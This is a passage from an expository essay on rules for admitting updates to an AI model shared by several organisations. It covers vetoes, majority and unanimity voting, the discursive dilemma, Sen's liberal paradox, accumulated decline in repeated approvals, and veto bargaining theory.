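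A wide margin can let harm build up in small steps. Suppose the fairness gap is 3 points, the limit is 5 and the margin is 1. Three updates that each widen the gap by 0.9 points would bring it to 5.7 without giving the fairness member a veto. The cooperative can prevent this by measuring every change from the starting model instead of the current one. The third update would then count as a change of 2.7 points, and the fairness member could refuse it. But once the gap has moved more than a point from where it started, the fairness member can veto every update that doesn't bring it back.

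Someone also has to decide whether an update affects a constraint. A proposer that wants its update admitted has a reason to underreport effects, and a constraint owner that wants more bargaining power has a reason to overstate them. A fixed test, agreed before anyone knows which updates will come, limits both problems, but it can miss effects that nobody thought to measure. Suppose the matching test fails to flag 5% of the updates that break the insurance limit, and the insurance validator misses 10% of those it reviews. The rule then admits 14.5% of the updates that break the limit. If the matching test misses 20%, the rule admits 28%.

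The wording of a constraint matters as much as the test. "No target selection for weapons" covers a fairly small set of abilities, but "nothing that could help an army" covers translation, map reading and scheduling, and would give its owner a veto over nearly every update. So the other members need a say in which constraints an owner can register. They also need to look for constraints that nobody owns. For example, if no member is responsible for the privacy of the patients in the medical claims, nobody can refuse an update because it leaks their records.

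Another possibility is to remove the harmful part of an update and keep the rest. In Yoon's framework, members admit or reject directions of change instead of whole tasks. For a small update $\Delta\theta$, the change in member $i$'s score is roughly $\nabla s_i \cdot \Delta\theta$, where $\nabla s_i$ gives the score's sensitivity to each weight. A projection subtracts the part that changes the score:

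$$\Delta\theta' = \Delta\theta - \frac{\nabla s_i \cdot \Delta\theta}{\|\nabla s_i\|^2}\,\nabla s_i$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the fairness score's sensitivities to them are $(3, 4)$, and the update is $(2, 1)$. The corrected update is $(0.8, -0.6)$, which leaves the fairness score roughly unchanged. If translation improved in proportion to the first weight, the correction would keep 40% of the improvement. The method needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, and the approximation gets worse for larger updates. Correcting for one owner can worsen another's score, so the validators would still have to test the result.

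### Combining by constraint or by party

So far, each owner has judged only its own constraint. Now suppose all three members judge an update on all three constraints, and each thinks the cooperative should admit the update only if it meets every limit.

| | Military limit met? | Insurance limit met? | Fairness limit met? | Admit the update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military member | yes | no | yes | no |
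| Insurance member | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fairness member | no | yes | yes | no |

If the members vote on each constraint separately, each constraint passes by two votes to one, so the update is admitted. If they vote on the update as a whole, all three reject it. The per-constraint veto also admits the update, because each constraint's owner finds that constraint satisfied.

List and Pettit call this conflict the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002). In their example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different condition, so each condition has majority support but nobody supports giving up the pay rise.

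Legal scholars had found a similar problem in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts only the first point, another only the second, and a third both. Each point passes two to one, so voting point by point makes the defendant liable, but a direct vote on liability clears the defendant two to one.

The majorities consist of different people, so few people, or none, may belong to all of them. List and Pettit conclude that a group can't always follow the majority of its members on every question and also hold consistent views. It may have to overrule a majority either on the conclusion or on one of the points that lead to it.

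The earlier design with nine validators, three for each constraint, combines results by constraint. The cooperative could instead group the validators by supplier. Each supplier would test all three constraints and approve an update only if it passes all three tests, and two of the three suppliers would have to approve it. The table uses the same error rates as before, with each validator missing 10% of violations and wrongly rejecting 5% of harmless updates.

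| How the nine results are combined | Updates that break one constraint admitted | Harmless updates refused |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for each constraint | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Majority of suppliers | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Combining by constraint rejects far fewer harmless updates and admits only slightly more harmful ones, so it is usually better for combining measurements. It is harder to defend when members' rejections express a lack of consent, because it can admit an update that every member opposes. A cooperative can guard against this by keeping the owners' vetoes and also requiring a quorum of members to accept the update as a whole.

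### Sen's liberal paradox

Private rights can conflict with unanimous preferences even when nobody makes a factual mistake. The Pareto principle requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for ranking options can always satisfy this principle and also respect at least two people's rights to decide something for themselves.

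Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread.

| Choice | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lewd reads it or nobody does | Lewd | Lewd reads it |
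| Prude reads it or nobody does | Prude | Nobody reads it |
| Prude reads it or Lewd does | Both agree | Prude reads it |

The group therefore prefers Lewd reading the book to nobody reading it, nobody reading it to Prude reading it, and Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. As Econlib notes, these preferences form a cycle, so every option loses to another.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, extended the result to expert judgments, which are closer to what validators produce. In one of their examples, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half answers yes to its own question and no to the other half's. Everyone therefore concludes that there won't be global warming, but if the committee accepts each half's answer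 to its own question, it has to conclude that there will be.

Dietrich and List prove that this conflict is unavoidable if the questions are connected closely enough, at least two members have such rights, and the rule has to handle every consistent set of judgments. The conflict doesn't arise when the rights cover unconnected questions, but they consider such cases rare and give the example of people who live on separate islands. Constraints on the same set of weights are unlikely to be that unconnected.

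### A right to block

An owner in the cooperative has less power than Lewd or Prude because it can refuse an update but can't force one through. Dietrich and List show that their result still holds for vetoes if a member can veto either answer to a question and the group must give one. Vetoing "no" then forces the group to answer "yes", so the veto amounts to a right to decide.

A per-constraint veto covers only changes. When an owner refuses an update, the current model stays, so the rule always returns a decision and there is no logical contradiction. But a series of such decisions can still go round in a circle. Suppose the book starts unread, and Lewd and Prude can each block only changes to their own reading:

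- Someone proposes giving the book to Lewd. This affects only Lewd's reading, and Lewd agrees.
- Someone proposes passing it to Prude. This affects both of them, and both agree.
- Someone proposes putting it away unread. This affects only Prude's reading, and Prude agrees.

The book is unread again, as it was at the start. Under unanimity, it would have stayed unread because Prude would have blocked the first change. An unrestricted veto prevents such cycles because its holder can block any step, whereas the holder of a per-constraint veto can block only some steps.

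This circle arises because Lewd and Prude compare each proposal with the current situation. If Prude's validator instead applies a fixed limit and rejects any outcome in which Prude reads the book, Lewd gets the book and keeps it, even though both would prefer Prude to have it. Limiting the parties to a right to block therefore removes Sen's contradiction, but they may still go in circles or get stuck with one outcome when both prefer another.

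van Hees (2000), in *Negative Freedom and the Liberal Paradoxes*, came to a mixed conclusion about a related idea, freedom as the absence of interference. Some sets of rules guarantee everyone a minimum of such freedom and still allow a stable outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. When everyone has as much of this freedom as possible, every stable outcome has that property, but van Hees found that many of these situations have no stable outcome at all.

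Conflict may come less from the validators themselves than from how their owners use them. Dietrich and List call a member tolerant if its judgments are compatible with whatever the others decide within their own rights. If the rights themselves are compatible, one tolerant member is enough to avoid the paradox, because the unanimity rule only requires the group to accept judgments that all members share, and the tolerant member's judgments never conflict with the others' rights. A validator that measures only insurance scoring and returns NotApplicable for everything else is tolerant as long as its limit is compatible with any verdict on the other constraints. The conflict returns when owners use their validators to express wider preferences, for example by rejecting a harmless update because it helps a competitor.

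### Nozick's and Gibbard's replies

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to treating rights as part of a group's ranking. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people exercise their rights first, which settles some facts about the world, and the group then chooses only among the remaining options. Prude's decision not to read the book removes one option and Lewd's decision to read it removes another, leaving the group nothing to rank. Both would still prefer Prude to read it, but Nozick doesn't think this preference entitles the group to override their choices.

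An admission rule can follow Nozick's order. The owners' limits first exclude some models, and the members then choose among the rest by majority or weighted vote. This treats the limits as fixed, which suits the military member's objection better than a fairness limit whose owner would trade it for better translation.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that rights can also conflict with each other, even without the Pareto principle. If two neighbours can each paint their own house white or yellow, and one wants the houses to match while the other wants them to differ, one of them will always have a reason to repaint. Two owners could alternate updates in the same way if each one's preferred setting depended on the other's.

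Gibbard's remedy for Sen's paradox was to let people give up a right when using it would leave them worse off. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive the right and read the book. The two could agree to this by contract, and both would be better off than if Lewd read it.

A per-constraint veto can include such waivers. The fairness member might accept a gap of 6 points for one update in return for a larger share of the revenue, while keeping its limit at 5 for all other updates. The agreement would also have to cover later updates, because the fairness member could take the payment and then propose an update that reverses the change. If that update affected only fairness, no other owner could refuse it. Prude's contract has the same problem. Once Prude has the book, Prude would still rather put it away, and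 the contract works only if it prevents that.

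## What happened when the rules were tried on one shared model

In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, a paper from November 2026, John O'Hare had three parties vote on changes to a shared decision rule by majority, by unanimity and with vetoes. Each voting rule failed in some way, and the votes leaked private information. O'Hare's final design doesn't use voting.

The paper considers organisations that all apply the same published rule and each hold private records showing where it is wrong. One such rule is a European standard for electronic parts in spacecraft, which lets a power transistor carry up to 80% of its rated voltage, or less if a radiation test supports a lower limit. For a transistor rated at 90 volts, the standard limit is 72 volts, but in one published NASA test, parts failed just above 65 volts. Companies keep many other results private because the tests are expensive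 and the results would show competitors which parts a company plans to use.

In the voting trial, each party checked proposed edits against its own records, which partly overlapped with the others'. The cases were synthetic, so O'Hare knew the correct decisions and could tell when a vote was wrong.

### What the votes let through

Under a two-out-of-three majority rule, an edit that harmed one party passed because the other two, which it didn't affect, voted for it. The insurance member in the earlier cooperative has the same problem. Two parties with opposite corrections also got them admitted in turn, so the model switched back and forth and kept whichever edit was admitted last. The majority cycles described earlier need three parties with conflicting rankings, but two were enough here, presumably because neither correction broke any of the third party's records.

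When some of the records were wrong, requiring unanimity let a mistaken party block a correct edit in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases (16%). That is close to the 14.3% calculated earlier for three independent validators that each wrongly reject 5% of harmless updates, but the 16% would change with the share of wrong records.

The unanimity rule also admitted bad edits. In one case, two parties' records supported conflicting limits, and the only limit that all three parties accepted fell in a range where one party had no records. The edit passed but broke as many decisions as it fixed. All three parties also passed an edit that flagged one reading at one temperature, although it reflected no real pattern and corrected nothing beyond that case.

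A party can object only to harm that shows up in its records. If it has test results at 50 and 60 volts but none in between, it will pass an edit that makes every decision at 55 volts wrong. If no party has records in that range, every validator will miss the harm. In the earlier formula for false admissions, $a^n$, this means $a = 1$, so requiring three passes is no safer than requiring one.

In a separate test, O'Hare had a party give a false value for its own correction, and the false value passed every party's veto. The vetoes checked only whether an edit made the model worse than before, and the false value was still better than no change. In the transistor example, suppose the owner's tests support a limit of 65 volts but the owner declares 70. The published limit is 72, so declaring 70 still improves the rule, and nobody else has the records to show that the limit should be lower.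 In O'Hare's test, the false value left 823,770 of the party's own inputs (0.65%) wrongly decided, and no other party could see these errors.

### What the votes gave away

A vote based on private records reveals something about those records. In O'Hare's trial, one party estimated another's private limit by proposing a series of edits and watching how the other party voted. After nine proposals, it estimated the limit at 37, when the true limit was 38.

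Suppose the limit is a whole number from 1 to 100 and its owner rejects any edit with a value above it. A rival proposes 50 and the owner rejects it, so the limit is below 50. The rival then proposes 25 and the owner passes it, so the limit is at least 25. Each answer roughly halves the remaining range, and because $2^7 = 128$, seven proposals are enough. The estimate may still be slightly off, because the owner votes based on its records, which may not match the true limit exactly.

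Publishing only the vote totals did not prevent the leak when the third party had no records in the relevant range. That party passed everything, so the rival could work out the owner's vote from the total. Sealed votes like those in Cortex-FL wouldn't help either, because voters open them later. Even if the votes stayed secret, a refusal under unanimity would show that the owner had rejected the edit. A cooperative can slow the leak by limiting how many proposals each member may make, but every verdict still reveals some information.

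### Deciding without a vote

O'Hare also tried letting a veto stand only if a test house repeated the disputed measurements and confirmed the veto. This resolved the conflicts and disclosed only 1 to 13 records. But the simulated test house always returned the true answer, so the rule could hardly have failed.

The final design gives the decision to an acceptance body, a neutral organisation that polls no party. Parties don't submit weights. They submit declarations, such as "for this part, reject anything above 65 volts", and the acceptance body works out the change in weights itself. It admits an edit only if:

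- the party is authorised to make declarations about that subject, and no existing edit uses the same weights;
- the edit does what the declaration describes for every possible input on that subject, and changes no decision on any other subject;
- removing the edit would restore the previous model exactly;
- the party reports that the edit corrects more of its records than it breaks, by a margin that chance would rarely produce;
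- the edit doesn't raise the error rate on that subject by more than a set margin on a reference set, which is a collection of labelled cases that no party chose.

To confine each edit to one subject, O'Hare reserves part of the network for each party. Leaving out some details, the network gives an item $x$ the score

$$f(x) = 1 - \sum_i \max(0,\, v_i(x)) - \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; \ell_k(x) - G\,(1 - s_k(x))\bigr)$$

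and accepts it if the score is at least ½. Here $v_i(x)$ is how far the item falls short of the published rule's $i$-th condition, and $\ell_k(x)$ is how far it falls short of party $k$'s stricter condition. The value of $s_k(x)$ is 1 if the item belongs to party $k$'s subject and 0 if it doesn't. $G$ is at least as large as any possible shortfall, so for items on other subjects party $k$'s term is always zero.

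Suppose the published rule requires a safety margin of 2, and party A raises it to 5 for its own parts. A part with a margin of 3 meets the published rule. If the part is A's, it falls short of A's condition by 2, so its score is $1 - 2 = -1$ and the network rejects it. If it is B's, A's term is zero, so the score is 1 and the network accepts it. In O'Hare's main experiments, on a 79-parameter network, no edit changed a decision about another party's items.

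This gives an owner the right to change its own subject, whereas a per-constraint veto gives it the right to block changes. The owner doesn't need a veto over other parties' edits because those edits can't affect its subject. Dietrich and List's example of people on separate islands, whose rights can't conflict, fits this arrangement well.

It could be applied to few AI models in its current form, because the acceptance body has to check every possible input. O'Hare considers this practical for up to a few hundred million inputs, and a language model has far more. O'Hare also accepts that if the network contains only the published rule, a table of exceptions kept beside the rule would make the same decisions.

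A bigger obstacle is that no application O'Hare knows of has a reference set yet. The set would have to cover the rare cases that edits change, and public labels for those are scarce. Without it, the acceptance body can confirm that an edit does what the declaration describes, but it has to trust the party's evidence that the edit is justified. In one test, O'Hare gave each party another party's records. As O'Hare had predicted, the evidence check didn't catch the switch. It let a declaration through 78% of the time, and 83% of those declarations made the rule less accurate.

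Parties could also probe the reference set, as they probed each other's votes. O'Hare proposes giving each party a fixed number of submissions and telling it only that an edit failed, not which cases the edit got wrong.

The design also allows only edits that tighten the published rule. In a test where the correct rule was more lenient than the published one, the parties' software proposed no edits and accuracy stayed at 93.5%, while a federated learning method that could loosen the rule reached 95.1%. A party can withdraw its own edit, but that only returns its subject to the published rule.

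Evidence for loosening a limit is also harder to collect. A single failure can show that a limit is too high for that batch of parts. To show with 90% confidence that at least 90% of parts survive, a laboratory must test 22 parts without a failure, because $0.9^{22}$ is just under 0.10. The largest batch in the real test reports that O'Hare compiled had 15 parts.

### How far to trust the trial

Majority voting's failure hardly needs an experiment, because an edit that harms only one party will get two passes if the other two vote only on their own records. The leak isn't specific to this trial either, since any vote that depends on private records can reveal something about them. The trial's numbers are less reliable. The 32 vetoes in 200 cases and the nine proposals depend on how O'Hare built the synthetic cases, and the voting results come from a pilot. O'Hare preregistered the later accuracy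 experiments, but they didn't compare the acceptance body with voting. Nobody tested whether a dishonest declaration could get past the acceptance body.

O'Hare is the paper's only author and directs DreamLab AI Consulting, which is applying for public funding to develop the mechanism and may sell services based on it. The code is private, but O'Hare offers it on request. The paper does report results that count against its own design. For example, a language model that saw the private records and the published rule decided 347 of 360 test cases correctly, against 348 for the edited network. The trial is good evidence that these voting rules can fail in the ways described, but it is weak evidence of how often they would.

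### Decline through repeated approval

A cooperative that keeps training its model may approve hundreds of updates, and small losses can add up even if every validator works as intended. Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy, and a validator passes any update that loses no more than 0.5 points compared with the current model. After 20 updates, accuracy could fall to 80% without any single update breaking the limit.

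Requiring unanimity doesn't prevent losses from accumulating if every validator compares updates with the current model. Suppose three members each allow their own score to fall by up to 0.5 points per update. Each update lowers two members' scores by 0.5 points each and raises the third's by 0.1, with the members taking turns to gain. Every update passes all three validators, but each member has lost 0.9 points after three updates and 9 points after 30.

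FLock's voters apply a check of this kind, with a floor of 95% of the previous round's score. If the score fell by the full 5% every round, after ten rounds it would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of its starting value.

Medical researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. In some drug trials, a new drug can pass if it is not much worse than an existing one. If each approved drug then becomes the standard for the next, the drugs can get steadily worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting manufacturers agree on a procedure for updates in advance and then release them without further review.

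Feng and colleagues simulated several procedures for a model with two measures of quality. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. A new model $f'$ was an acceptable replacement for a model $f$ if each measure $m_k$ satisfied

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon$$

and at least one measure improved. The margin $\epsilon$ was 5 percentage points, and the test data had to provide statistical evidence that the new model met the condition.

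In one simulation, every proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the developer alternated which measure got worse. Two such updates in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the developer started with a weak model and proposed models that improved for 15 steps, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. The table gives averages over 50 runs. Specificity ended within half a point of sensitivity in every case.

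| New model compared with | Declining proposals: final sensitivity | Updates approved | Rising and falling proposals: final sensitivity | Updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (never update) | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |
| Current model | 71.5% | 8.9 | 80.1% | 2.7 |
| First model | 77.9% | 1.2 | 74.9% | 42.4 |
| Every model approved so far | 77.8% | 1.0 | 79.9% | 1.9 |

When the proposals declined in quality, comparing each update with the current model reduced sensitivity by about 7 points, while comparing it with the first model reduced it by only about 1. In the other simulation, comparing with the first model worked badly because that model was so weak that almost any proposal looked acceptable beside it. The procedure therefore kept approving updates even while they were getting worse.

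### Which earlier model to use

Let $m_t$ be the model's accuracy after $t$ updates, and suppose the tolerance is 0.5 points. Comparing each update only with the current model allows $m_t$ to fall to $m_0 - 0.5t$. Comparing only with the first model keeps accuracy at or above $m_0 - 0.5$, but that floor doesn't rise as the model improves, so neither comparison is enough. Comparing with every approved model keeps accuracy within 0.5 points of the best one so far.

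| New model compared with | Lowest accuracy after 20 updates from 90% | Lowest accuracy if the model first improves to 94%, then has 20 more updates |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80% | 84% |
| First model | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Every model approved so far | 89.5% | 93.5% |

These figures assume that the validator measures accuracy perfectly. With 1,000 test cases and a model that is 90% accurate, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000}$, or about 0.95 points. A loss of 0.5 points is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, but a total loss of 10 points is obvious. Comparing with an older model can reveal a decline that the comparisons at each update miss.

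Comparing each update with every approved model delayed some good updates, because Feng and colleagues used stricter statistical tests to keep the overall number of errors low. In a simulation where proposals improved quickly, the model in use had an average specificity of 75.3% under this procedure, against 77.0% when they compared updates only with the current model. Specificity ended at about 80% under both procedures.

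The method also works badly when conditions change so much that old results no longer predict which model is better. In a simulation where the models' relative performance kept reversing, it ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for never updating. Feng and colleagues concluded that an automatic procedure couldn't keep errors under control indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggested that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

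Their procedure also tests each model only on data collected after the developer proposed it, so the developer can't have fitted the model to the test. This requires a steady supply of new data. The FDA acknowledges that assembling a new dataset for every modification may not always be practical, and describes research into approving updates by reusing one central benchmark. An acceptance body with a single reference set would need a similar method.

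The choice of comparison also matters in O'Hare's design. When each owner has only one reserved place in the network, it has to withdraw its old edit before submitting a new one. Withdrawal returns the subject to the published rule, so the reference test compares the new edit with that rule, not the old edit. Losses therefore can't build up from one replacement to the next, but an owner could replace a good edit with a much worse one if the new one was still about as good as the published rule. To prevent that, the acceptance body would also have to compare each new edit with the best one it had admitted for that subject.

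## Whether a unanimous veto gives control to the strictest or most obstructive party

Under unanimity, any member can refuse an update, but the proposer decides what the next one will contain. A member could therefore hold a veto for years without ever getting the model it wants.

### Who sets the limit and who picks the model

Suppose a research lab, a bank and a school share a chatbot and disagree about how readily it should refuse requests. On a scale from 0 (it refuses nothing) to 1 (it refuses everything), the current model is at 0.2. The lab's ideal is 0.3, the bank's is 0.6 and the school's is 0.9. Each member passes an update unless it moves the model further from that member's ideal.

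The lab is now 0.1 away from its ideal, so it accepts anything up to 0.4, which is 0.1 away on the other side. The bank and the school are much further from their ideals and would accept any increase. Unanimity therefore admits nothing above 0.4. The lab's validator is binding, meaning that it sets the limit because every other validator would allow more. Under a two-out-of-three majority, the bank and the school could move the model to 0.9 without the lab's approval.

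| Proposer | Its best result under unanimity | Its best result under majority |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bank | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| School | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the school proposes 0.4 under unanimity, the lab ends up exactly as far from its ideal as before. The lab's veto prevented 0.9, but only the bank and the school benefit from the update. The lab gets its ideal only if it or another member proposes 0.3.

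Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out the theory of such take-it-or-leave-it proposals in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and puts one figure to a referendum. If the voters reject it, a fallback set by law applies, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The voters can't amend the proposal, so they approve any figure that a majority prefers to the fallback.

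For example, suppose the voter in the middle wants to spend $10 million and minds overspending as much as underspending. The superintendent can get $12 million if the fallback is $8 million, and $20 million if the fallback is nothing. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, because a tolerable fallback makes it easier for voters to reject a proposal.

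The current model is the fallback for an admission rule. With the school proposing under unanimity, the result depends on where the model starts.

| Current model | Highest value that all three members pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | no increase |

A veto helps a member most when that member already likes the current model. If the model starts at 0 and the lab's ideal is 0.3, the lab will accept an update as far as 0.6, because that is no further from its ideal than the current model is.

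Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote and a proposer that knows exactly what the voters want. In a cooperative, the lab could refuse an offer of 0.4 and hope for a better one next month. The school also may not know the lab's limit, though it could find out by probing, as one party did in O'Hare's trial.

The lab can do better still if it can permanently fix its validator to reject anything above 0.3. The school then does best to propose 0.3, and the lab gets its ideal model without proposing anything. This is the only way strictness alone can turn a veto into control. But the school could also fix its validator to reject anything below 0.4. No update would then pass both validators, and the model would stay at 0.2, although all three members prefer 0.3 to 0.2.

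Taking turns as proposer would share out the proposer's advantage, but wouldn't raise the 0.4 limit.

### When an extra veto changes nothing

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) shows why counting a rule's vetoes can mislead about how obstructive the rule is. A veto player is any person or body that must agree before a change can be made. The winset is the set of outcomes that can defeat the status quo. Under unanimity, these are the outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. In the chatbot example, the winset runs from 0.2 to 0.4. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged.

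Adding the bank's veto doesn't change which updates pass. An update from 0.2 to 0.4 is an improvement for everyone whose ideal is above the midpoint, 0.3, and a tie for anyone whose ideal is exactly 0.3. The lab and the school both pass it, so the bank, whose ideal lies between theirs, must pass it too. The same argument works for every other update, wherever the model starts. In Tsebelis's term, the lab and the school "absorb" the bank. A new member with an ideal of 0.1 would change which updates pass, because it would reject every increase from 0.2.

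The rule also holds when members disagree about several behaviours. Suppose they score both the chatbot's readiness to refuse and the length of its answers from 0 to 6. Three members have ideals of (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), which form a triangle. The current model is at (6, 6), and all three members would accept a move to (3, 3).

A fourth member with an ideal of (2, 2), inside the triangle, would also accept the move, along with any other move the first three agree on. Members prefer the new model if their ideals are on its side of the line that crosses the path between the old and new models halfway along, at right angles. If all three corners of the triangle are on that side, so is everything inside it. A member with an ideal of (5, 5), outside the triangle, would reject the move because it would take the model from 1.4 to 2.8 away from that ideal.

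Tsebelis gives the French president as an example. When the right held a majority in parliament under the Socialist president François Mitterrand, he refused to sign the government's decrees, so the government had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws. A president from the majority can also refuse to sign but has little reason to.

The absorption rule assumes that every member cares about the same behaviours and judges a model by its distance from an ideal. The test is slightly different for validators with fixed limits. An extra validator is redundant if it passes every update that all the others pass. If one validator caps the fairness gap at 5 points, a second that caps it at 8 is redundant. The insurance validator in the earlier cooperative isn't redundant, because no other validator measures insurance scoring.

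A redundant validator can still reject harmless updates by mistake, and its owner can use the veto to bargain. For example, the bank never disagrees with both of its partners about the chatbot, but it could still demand money for its consent.

A complete list of veto players isn't enough to predict which model the members will end up with. The book chapter *Veto Players* points out that many veto players with divergent preferences make change less likely, but that predicting the actual policy requires knowing who proposes and who responds.

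### Strictness depends on the direction of change

In the chatbot example, the lab sets the limit even though it is the most permissive member, because it wants the fewest refusals and the updates would add refusals.

Now suppose the chatbot starts at 0.95 and the members are considering updates that make it refuse less. The school's ideal is 0.9, only 0.05 away, so it accepts nothing below 0.85. The bank would accept a decrease to 0.25, and the lab would accept any decrease. This time the strictest member sets the limit, but in both cases the member that sets it is the one that needs change least.

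Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a case where a unanimous veto favors the most permissive party. They consider AI chips that enforce rules agreed between states, where every state in a group of approvers has to sign each change to the rules. A new safety rule then needs the consent of the state that worries least about the risk, so the risk tolerance of the whole system is "dominated by the most risk-tolerant approver" and generally rises as the group grows. Aarne and Petrie still see an advantage in requiring unanimity, because it prevents one bloc from using the rules to pursue its own political goals.

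The effect of numbers is easy to calculate in the chatbot example. Suppose the model is at 0.2, and the highest value that each member would accept is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. With $n$ members, the lowest of these limits averages

$$0.2 + \frac{0.8}{n+1}$$

This gives 0.4 for three members, 0.28 for nine and 0.24 for 19. Under majority rule, the middle member's limit applies, and it averages 0.6 in all three cases.

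Requiring unanimity lets one party block an update that would remove a dangerous ability, as in the earlier case of the targeting tasks, just as it lets one party block an update that would add one. People who defend unanimity as the cautious rule usually have the second kind of update in mind. Being cautious about changing the model is the same as being cautious about harm only while the current model is safe.

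### Holding out for a better deal

A member may also refuse an update it likes, to get something in return for its consent. The member that loses least if the update is rejected is best placed to do this. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, modelled groups that bargain over how to divide a benefit, with a risk that talks break down. Under unanimity, each party's expected share rises with what it would receive after a breakdown. A member with a good model of its own can therefore ask for more than one that depends on the shared model.

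Bargaining is harder when nobody knows how much the others really object. Suppose an update would earn a cooperative $60,000 per member, which the members can divide as they like. Each member is equally likely to suffer $100,000 of harm or none, and only that member knows which. An obvious deal is to pay $100,000 to each member that reports harm and split the rest equally among the others. If the total reported harm exceeds the total earnings, the update fails.

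With three members, the earnings are $180,000, enough to compensate one harmed member but not two. If the others are honest, an unharmed member that reports honestly earns $35,000 on average. If it falsely claims harm, it collects $100,000 only when neither of the others reports harm, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise there is no update and no payment. Lying therefore earns $25,000 on average, less than reporting honestly.

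With 100 members, the earnings are $6 million, and the total harm is below that about 97% of the time. An unharmed member can expect about $20,000 by being honest and about $98,000 by lying, because one extra claim hardly ever makes the update fail. Every unharmed member has a reason to lie. If they all do, the claims total $10 million and the update fails, even though it would almost certainly have been worth having.

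No payment scheme can make unanimity work reliably in large groups. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when everyone has to agree and each person's gain or loss is private and independent of the others', the probability that the group accepts a worthwhile change falls to zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows the change is worthwhile. This is a strong argument against unanimity in a federation of hundreds of organisations, but a much weaker one in a cooperative of three.

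*Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) studies what a veto is worth over many rounds. Three players divide a fixed sum in each round, and only one of them has a veto. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, which passes if the veto player and at least one other player accept it. If the proposal fails, the previous round's division stays in force.

The veto player can play the other two off against each other. Suppose there are 60 tokens, and the current division gives the veto player 20, one of the others 40 and the last player nothing. The veto player needs only one partner, and the player with nothing is cheap to win over. Let $s$ be the richer partner's current share, and let $\delta$ be the weight that players put on the next round relative to this one. In Nunnari's solution, the poorer partner accepts

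$$\frac{\delta}{3 - 2\delta}\, s$$

The player receiving the veto player's offer asks for more than zero because a richer veto player will leave less to share in later rounds. The veto player keeps the rest, and in the next round makes its offer to the player that has just lost everything.

| Weight on the next round | Veto player's tokens at the start | After its first proposal | After its second |
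|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20 | 50 | 57.5 |
| 3/4 | 20 | 40 | 50 |

When another player proposes, the veto player refuses any cut to its share, so its share never falls and eventually approaches the whole sum. Nunnari proves that no other division can last if players care little enough about the future. More patient players may be able to sustain a division in which everyone keeps something.

Nunnari tested the theory on 96 students, who divided 60 tokens, worth $2, in each round. A die roll decided whether a game continued, with a chance of 1/2 in some sessions and 3/4 in others. Once the veto player held at least 40 tokens, the next division took it below 40 only 2% to 3% of the time. But the students often protected equal shares. When every player had at least 15 tokens, the division stayed that way in the next round 55% of the time in the shorter games and 80% in the longer ones, whereas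 the theory predicts that such a division will collapse at once.

These results are a warning about rules that give only one member a veto, such as the earlier weighted vote with weights of 50, 49 and 1. They don't carry over to unanimity, where the other two players could refuse to give up their tokens. A single veto is therefore more dangerous in this respect than a veto for everyone. The theory also shows that a veto player that can never propose keeps exactly its starting share in every round, which confirms that the power to block differs from the power to choose.

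A veto still slows decisions even when it gains its holder little. *Essays on veto bargaining games*, a dissertation, reports laboratory experiments in which groups with a veto player took longer to decide than groups without one, even though the money at stake shrank by 5% or 50% whenever a proposal failed.

One remedy is to limit how often a member may use its veto. If the bank has three vetoes a year, it can't threaten to block every update and has to save them for the updates it cares about most. The proportional veto described earlier rations vetoes over a fixed list of models, and *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (Kondratev and Ianovski, 2024) compares several voting rules built on that principle. But updates arrive one at a time, so a member has to decide whether to use a veto before it knows what will come next.

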